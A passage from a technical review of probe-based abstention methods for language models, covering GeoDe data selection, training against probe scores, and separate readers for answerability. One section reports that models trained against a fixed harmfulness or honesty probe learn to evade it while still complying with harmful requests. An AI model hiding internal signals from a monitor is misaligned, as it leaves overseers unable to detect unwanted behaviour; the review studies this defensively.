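| With probe, no correct answers lost in calibration | 67.85 | 61.94 |
| With probe, at most 0.5% lost in calibration | 80.56 | 74.05 |

The model abstained slightly less often after learning to answer, and the probe also helped less. The probe added 11.4 percentage points before training and 7.3 afterwards with the strict limit, and 24.1 before and 19.4 afterwards with the looser one.

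Zhang leaves the cause open. The probe may have become worse at ranking unanswerable questions below answerable ones. Or a few correct answers with unusually low scores may have forced a lower threshold. This is a particular risk under the strict limit, where a single answer can set the threshold. The probe's training set also included the 677 questions the model had just been trained on. If the model was unusually confident on those, the probe may have learned a distinction that was weaker on new questions. The result comes from one training run, and because the probe reads logits, the result can't show whether earlier layers lost the signal.

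Comparing the AUROC of the two probes on the same test questions would show whether the ranking got worse. Fitting the new probe on questions the model hadn't trained on would test the effect of reusing data. A developer who continues to train a model should run both checks before relying on an existing probe, and reset the threshold even if the ranking hasn't changed.

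## Using the answerability signal in training or outside the model

A developer who has found a useful signal in the hidden states can build on it in three ways:

- Use a probe to choose the training examples. This suits a model that other people will run, because they won't need the probe.
- Add the probe's score to the training objective. This is the riskiest choice, because the model can learn to change the score without changing its behaviour.
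- Leave the weights alone and add a separate reader, a classifier outside the model that determines whether the system answers or abstains. This suits a developer who controls the software around the model and may want to adjust the threshold later.

### Choosing training examples

Labels from a model's own answers are least reliable near its knowledge boundary, where the same question can count as known in one run and unknown in the next. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a probe to remove such questions from the training data. Their method, GeoDe, has five steps:

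1. The model answers 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. Those it gets right count as known and the rest as unknown.
2. A logistic probe learns to separate the two groups from the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the question. Another version reads the last token of the model's answer.
3. The probe scores the remaining training questions by their distance from its boundary, d = (w · h + b) / ‖w‖. A positive distance means "known" and a negative one "unknown".
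4. GeoDe keeps the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary.
5. Fine-tuning uses the reference answer as the target for questions on the known side and "I don't know" for those on the unknown side.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with w = (3, 4) and b = −25. A question with the hidden state (7, 6) has a distance of 4, so it probably keeps its answer. A question at (1, 2) has a distance of −2.8 and probably gets "I don't know". A question at (4, 3) has a distance of −0.2, so GeoDe would discard it.

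The table compares GeoDe with R-Tuning and with Probe-Tuning, which uses the probe's labels but doesn't discard any questions. The score combines answering known questions correctly with declining unknown ones, and all the training questions came from TriviaQA:

| Model and training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
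| Llama-3-8B, Probe-Tuning | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Probe-Tuning | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

GeoDe beat Probe-Tuning in all eight comparisons, so discarding the borderline questions helped. Using the probe's labels alone gave mixed results. The gain depends on how many questions remain. When An and colleagues kept 50% of the questions instead of 25%, Qwen's TriviaQA score fell to 75.6, barely above R-Tuning. It fell to 73.4 when they kept 12.5%.

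A developer can also filter out borderline questions without a probe by sampling ten answers to each question and keeping only the questions where all ten are correct or all ten are wrong. An and colleagues describe this method as inferior to GeoDe, but for Qwen on TriviaQA it scored 76.2, between the two versions of GeoDe (77.6 and 75.6). The probe's clearer advantage is that it needs only one pass through each new question.

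#### Errors inherited from the probe

GeoDe discards questions near the probe's boundary but keeps the probe's confident mistakes, because it labels each question by the side of the boundary it falls on, whether or not the model can answer it. If the probe tends to classify questions with obscure names as unanswerable, a question about an obscure painter could get "I don't know" as its target even though the model can answer it correctly. If the probe wrongly classifies a question as answerable, the target is a reference answer the model hasn't learned, which trains it to state facts it can't support. A simple safeguard is to generate one answer for each selected question and drop the question if the answer's correctness doesn't match the probe's label.

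Over-abstention also remains a problem. In one test, An and colleagues gave the models passages that contained the correct answer. GeoDe reduced wrong answers from 28.8% to 9.2%, but correct answers fell from 71.2% to 51.5%, so it lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it prevented. Probe-Tuning lost about one correct answer for every four wrong ones it prevented.

The probe in GeoDe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, rather than whether the question is answerable. On SelfAware's unanswerable questions, Qwen abstained 88.3% of the time with GeoDe and 82.6% with R-Tuning, but this test included no answerable questions. Questions about a passage usually have human labels already, so an answerability probe may be more useful for finding labels that look wrong, which can then be checked manually.

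### Training on the probe's score

A probe can also supply the training signal directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this for harmful and dishonest responses. The model writes a response, and the probe gives each token a score z, which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. The loss is

loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL(original model ‖ new model)

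A token with a score of 2 contributes 3 to the average, and a token with a score of −1 or lower contributes nothing. The KL term keeps the model's responses to ordinary prompts close to the original model's.

When the probe was fixed, its part of the loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 in every case.

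For example, suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, with unwanted responses near (3, 3) and good ones near (0, 0), and the probe reads only the first number. Training can move the unwanted responses to (0, 3). The probe then scores them as good, but the second number still distinguishes them, and later layers can use it to produce the same behaviour. A refitted probe would read the second number, so further training would have to change that number too.

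The paper's remedy is therefore to train the probe a little more after every update to the model, using the new model's hidden states on the same labelled examples as before. This greatly reduced harmful responses. It also raised the honesty score of Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with several linear probes together. These gains are probably a little inflated, because the paper used the same 100 prompts to pick the best checkpoint and to score it.

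The information also remained after training. New linear probes still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before. This is evidence that training on a probe doesn't have to ruin later monitoring. But the test used labelled examples from datasets, and a probe might do worse on the trained model's own remaining failures, which a monitor has to catch.

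#### Applying this to abstention

These results concern harmfulness and honesty, so they show only what could happen with answerability. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites work closer to this topic by Prasad and colleagues (2026), who used probe scores as a reward to reduce hallucinations. It also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who found that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion of the detectors.

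For training abstention with a probe, unsupported answers would be a better target than unanswerable questions. A model can make its response less harmful, but it can't make an unanswerable question answerable, so training it to lower an "unanswerable" score would reward it for hiding the signal. A probe could look for unsupported answers in the hidden states of the response.

Another option is to run the question through a frozen copy of the original model, apply the probe to that copy, and reward the trained model for abstaining when the probe classifies the question as unanswerable. Training doesn't change the copy's hidden states, so the trained model can't raise its reward by shifting its own hidden states. The trained model would still learn the probe's mistakes, as with GeoDe.

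The score also doesn't specify what a good response is. After training against harmfulness, one model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses were garbled. At most 1% of responses were explicit refusals. The honesty results were better. When asked for proof that *T. rex* never existed, the trained model replied that it had existed. A developer who tries this for abstention should probably combine it with abstention and clarification targets, so that the model also learns what to write.

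### Letting a separate reader decide

A separate reader avoids these training problems because the model is never trained on the reader's score. The simplest version applies a probe to the model's hidden state for each question and replaces the answer with a fixed abstention when the score passes a threshold.

#### Blocking database queries

Suppose a sales database doesn't record returned goods, and a manager asks which product customers return most often. A model might write a query that counts cancelled orders instead. The query would run without an error, and the manager might never notice the substitution.

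In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to stop unanswerable queries before the model writes any code. The prompt contains the question and a description of the database. A small network reads the hidden states of every token at one middle layer, estimates the probability that the question is answerable, and blocks the query if that probability is too low. Most of the tokens describe tables irrelevant to the question and could obscure evidence that a single needed column is missing, so the network includes a gate that can learn to reduce their influence.

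Across four datasets, the average F1 score was 88.5 with Llama-3.1-8B and 88.8 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 82.9 and 84.6 for the best competing methods. The reader adds about 2 milliseconds and saves the computation of writing a query whenever it blocks one. Ren and colleagues report that about 300 labelled examples are enough to train it. But they trained a separate reader for each dataset, so the results don't show how well a reader would transfer to a new kind of database. The test sets had only 300 questions each, so differences on any single dataset are uncertain.

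#### Reading the commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues built a reader from the components that they had linked to the commit-abstain margin. It takes the contributions of 16 to 64 components to the margin, adds a few summary statistics, and uses a small neural network to estimate whether the question is answerable. The table averages its accuracy over ten models and three datasets:

| Basis for the decision | Accuracy |
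|---|---|
| Sign of the margin | 69.2% |
| Network using the same number of other components | 69.4% |
| HaMI, an existing detector that uses whole hidden states | 79.2% |
| Network using the circuit | 81.4% |

The other components barely outperformed the margin, so the choice of components matters. But HaMI, which doesn't require finding a circuit first, came within about two points. The paper doesn't compare against an ordinary logistic probe or a difference of means, which would be the natural alternatives for a developer.

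The circuit reader mostly corrected over-abstention. It lowered the rate of wrongly abstaining from 32.0% to 12.7%, but the rate of wrongly answering fell only from about 30% to 25%. The second pair of figures is estimated from the overall accuracy, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

The reader also transferred fairly well. Nguyen and colleagues applied it without retraining to HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and to SelfAware. The reader beat the sign of the margin in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by 6.9 points on average.

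#### Reading a model that has changed

A reader works best on hidden states like those used to fit it, so changing the model can make the reader less accurate. Luo, He and colleagues had this problem when they tried to improve a model's answers and read its answerability signal at the same time. They trained a small network that adds an input-dependent vector to the hidden states at three middle layers. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 50.8% to 72.5% on a test that asks for the more plausible of two explanations.

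It also disturbed the signal. On HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset not used to fit the answerability direction, the direction's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.836. One solution is to run the model twice, once without the added vectors to read the signal and once with them to answer. The researchers wanted to avoid the second run, so they trained a map M that reconstructs the original hidden state from the edited one:

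minimise the average of ‖M(h edited) − h original‖²

The developer can get these pairs by running the model on the same prompts with and without the edits, so the map needs no answerability labels. The system applies the map, scores the reconstructed state, and either abstains or returns the answer from the same run. On HellaSwag the map raised the AUROC to 0.888, which recovers 63% of the loss:

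(0.888 − 0.836) / (0.919 − 0.836) = 0.63

The loss was smaller in larger models, at only 0.016 with 7 billion parameters. Mapping also worked after ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which lowered the direction's AUROC on the explanation test from 0.962 to 0.811 in the smallest model. A new map restored it to 0.962. A developer whose old probe fails after further training could therefore try a map like this before collecting new labels.

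Luo, He and colleagues also tested the full system, named YOPO (You Only Pass Once), on four reading datasets, with three model sizes and three ways of editing the hidden states. It beat the unmodified model in 31 of 36 settings and was within 3 points of the two-run version in 34. The editing networks were trained only on answerable questions, and the edited models rarely abstained on their own. Without the reader, their accuracy across answerable and unanswerable questions was only 15% to 55%, so a model improved this way still needs the reader when it is used.

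#### Training the judgment into the model

Luo, He and colleagues also trained the editing network and LoRA to judge whether a passage contains the answer. The table gives the accuracy of these judgments for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four reading datasets. Asking the model takes no training, so it has one figure:

| Method | Same dataset as training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3% | 71.3% |
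| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |

The researchers conclude that a system should decide whether to abstain by reading the model's hidden state, never by training the model to abstain. The pattern also held in three other models, but the comparison favours the direction because they gave it a new threshold for each dataset and left the trained versions unadjusted. They set each threshold at the median score, which requires no labels but works only because exactly half the questions were unanswerable. In practice, the developer would have to know or estimate that share. Comparing the AUROC of all the methods on the new datasets would show how much of the gap comes from the threshold.

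#### Choosing when to check a premise

A reader can also be used to choose which instructions the model gets. Wagner tested this on Reddit questions from CREPE, 120 with false premises and 120 with sound ones. When the prompt only asked for an answer, Llama-3.1-8B never explicitly challenged a false premise. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. For example, it wrongly objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

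Wagner then used a probe to select the 35% of questions most likely to have a false premise, and gave the premise-checking prompt only for those. The table shows the percentage of premises that each model challenged:

| When the model gets the premise-checking prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: false | Llama-3.1-8B: sound | Qwen2.5-7B: false | Qwen2.5-7B: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
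| For a random 35% of questions | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| For the 35% selected by the probe | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

The probe helped, since random selection with the same number of checks did much worse. But it also cut the share of false premises Llama challenged from 74% to 42%.

Wagner reports that the probe roughly tripled the precision of the challenges. By the usual definition, the share of challenges aimed at false premises, Llama's precision rose from 56% to 75% when half the premises were false. If about a quarter were false, as in CREPE as a whole, it would rise from about 30% to about 50%.

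A model can also be right to challenge a false premise but give a wrong correction. Under the premise-checking prompt, an automatic check confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises as correct, although it missed some valid ones with unusual wording. A probe can identify which questions to challenge, but correcting their premises still depends on the model's knowledge.

#### Separate thresholds for answerability and correctness

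Because answerability and correctness are different signals, Wagner also tested a system that shows an answer only if the question's answerability score and the model's confidence in its answer each exceed a separate threshold. Wagner required the system to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and show at most 50% of the model's wrong answers to answerable ones.

A low error rate on a small sample doesn't prove that a system meets such a limit. With Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the system answered one of 28 unanswerable questions, a rate of under 4%. But the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, so the system failed the check against the 15% limit. Wagner therefore used one set of questions to choose the thresholds, a second to check the upper bounds on the error rate, and a third to measure performance.

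For Llama-3.1-8B, all four rules in the table met both limits. The table shows how many of the model's 16 correct answers in the final test each rule kept:

| Rule | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| One threshold on answer confidence | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| One threshold on answerability | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Separate thresholds for both | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| One threshold on a learned combination of both | 13 of 16 (81%) |

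Using both signals seems much better than using either alone, but with 16 correct answers the percentages are rough. The learned combination kept one more answer than the separate thresholds, but with separate thresholds a developer can see which signal blocked an answer and adjust its threshold.

The result also depends on how Wagner divided the data. Over 100 random divisions, the system with two thresholds met both limits 68 times for Llama and only 18 times for Gemma 2 2B. Limits on false premises made the system withhold many more answers to sound questions. To answer no more than 15% of CREPE's false-premise questions, it had to withhold its answers to at least three quarters of the sound ones.

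#### Reading the signal during reasoning

A developer can use a probe to score a reasoning model's hidden states while the model is still working, then stop the reasoning or prompt the model to abstain, which could save a lot of computation. The steering that Xiros and colleagues triggered with their knowledge probe worked in only two of four models, but stopping a model from outside wouldn't depend on steering. The developer should compare the probe with a text classifier that sees the same partial reasoning, in case the probe detects only doubts that the model has already written down.

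### Abstention without abstention training

If a separate component decides when to abstain, a developer can train the model only to answer well. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach, which it calls TAPS. The model is first trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A separate confidence estimator is then fitted, and answers are withheld when their estimated confidence is below an adjustable threshold.

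To compare this fairly with abstention training, they set the threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions, called the coverage c. The risk r is the share of those answers that are wrong. It depends on how well the system answers and how well it chooses what to withhold:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate without abstention. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of unanswered questions that the starting model got wrong.

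Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, the system answers 80 questions. It has corrected 8 errors and introduced 3 new ones, so G_ans is 5/80 = 0.0625. Of the 20 questions it withholds, the starting model got 15 wrong, so G_dis is 0.75. The risk is

0.40/0.80 − 0.0625 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.25

This matches a direct count, since 40 − 5 − 15 leaves 20 wrong answers out of 80.

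Zhang and colleagues used this formula to study TruthRL, a training method that scores correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. Of the questions on which the TruthRL model abstained, the starting model answered an average of 84.3% incorrectly. A separate estimator based on how much sampled answers vary in meaning did about as well, at 84.6%, without changing the model. TruthRL's advantage over that estimator came from better answers, not from better choices about when to abstain.

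TAPS tries to combine the two strengths. The table gives the average percentage of wrong answers for three models on three sets of factual questions. Each row compares the methods at the coverage of the abstention-trained model:

| Abstention training method | Abstention-trained model | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
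| UCPO, another reinforcement learning method | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

TAPS did much better than R-Tuning and UCPO. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with TruthRL while varying TruthRL's abstention reward. TAPS had lower risk in 17 of these 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. On the other two models, TAPS was slightly worse on average.

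The adjustable threshold may matter more in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. By the break-even rule, a model trained with these rewards should answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered differed by less than 5 percentage points across the three versions. A developer who wanted a more cautious model might therefore retrain it and see little change, whereas with TAPS they would only need to move the threshold.

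Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe refitted on the trained model's hidden states was about as accurate as the original probe had been before training, so refitting should be a standard step.

All the questions in these tests had answers, so the results concern the knowledge boundary. The reward penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, which probably makes the model attempt unanswerable questions more often. An assistant that receives such questions would need a second reader for answerability, as in Wagner's system with two thresholds.

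### Comparing the designs

| | Probe chooses examples | Probe score in the objective | Separate reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to hidden states | While preparing the data | Throughout training | For every question in use |
| Adjusting how often the system abstains | Needs retraining or a new prompt | Needs retraining or a new prompt | Move the threshold |
| Transfer to other datasets | Gains of 0.5 to 5.3 points over R-Tuning | Tested on harmfulness and honesty, not abstention | Good for a fixed direction after a threshold reset |
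| Extra cost in use | None | None | From a few milliseconds to a second run |
| Probe as an independent check | Partly compromised | Fixed probe fails, new probes still work | Model has no incentive to evade it |

The choice often depends on whether the model's hidden states are accessible. Commercial models usually return only text, so a probe can't be used with them in any of the three roles. The two-threshold system can still work if the interface provides token probabilities, because its answerability score can come from asking the model whether it can answer. In Wagner's tests, though, that score was less accurate than a probe's.

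For an application on an open model, a separate reader is the best place to start. It is easy to build and remove, and a developer can adjust its threshold to suit the application. Its main weakness is that a fixed refusal includes no question about the missing detail and no correction of a false premise. A developer can address this by using the reader to select a prompt, as Wagner did, or by training the model on clarification and correction targets and refitting the reader afterwards.

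Choosing training examples with a probe makes more sense when the model has to abstain without help, for instance because its developer will publish the weights. The probe is then less useful as a check, because a model trained on its labels will tend to agree with it, even where both are wrong. A separate reader can't be used to find its own mistakes either. The developer should therefore test both the system's responses and any probe that monitors them on a set of human-labeled questions that isn't used to fit probes, select examples or choose checkpoints.
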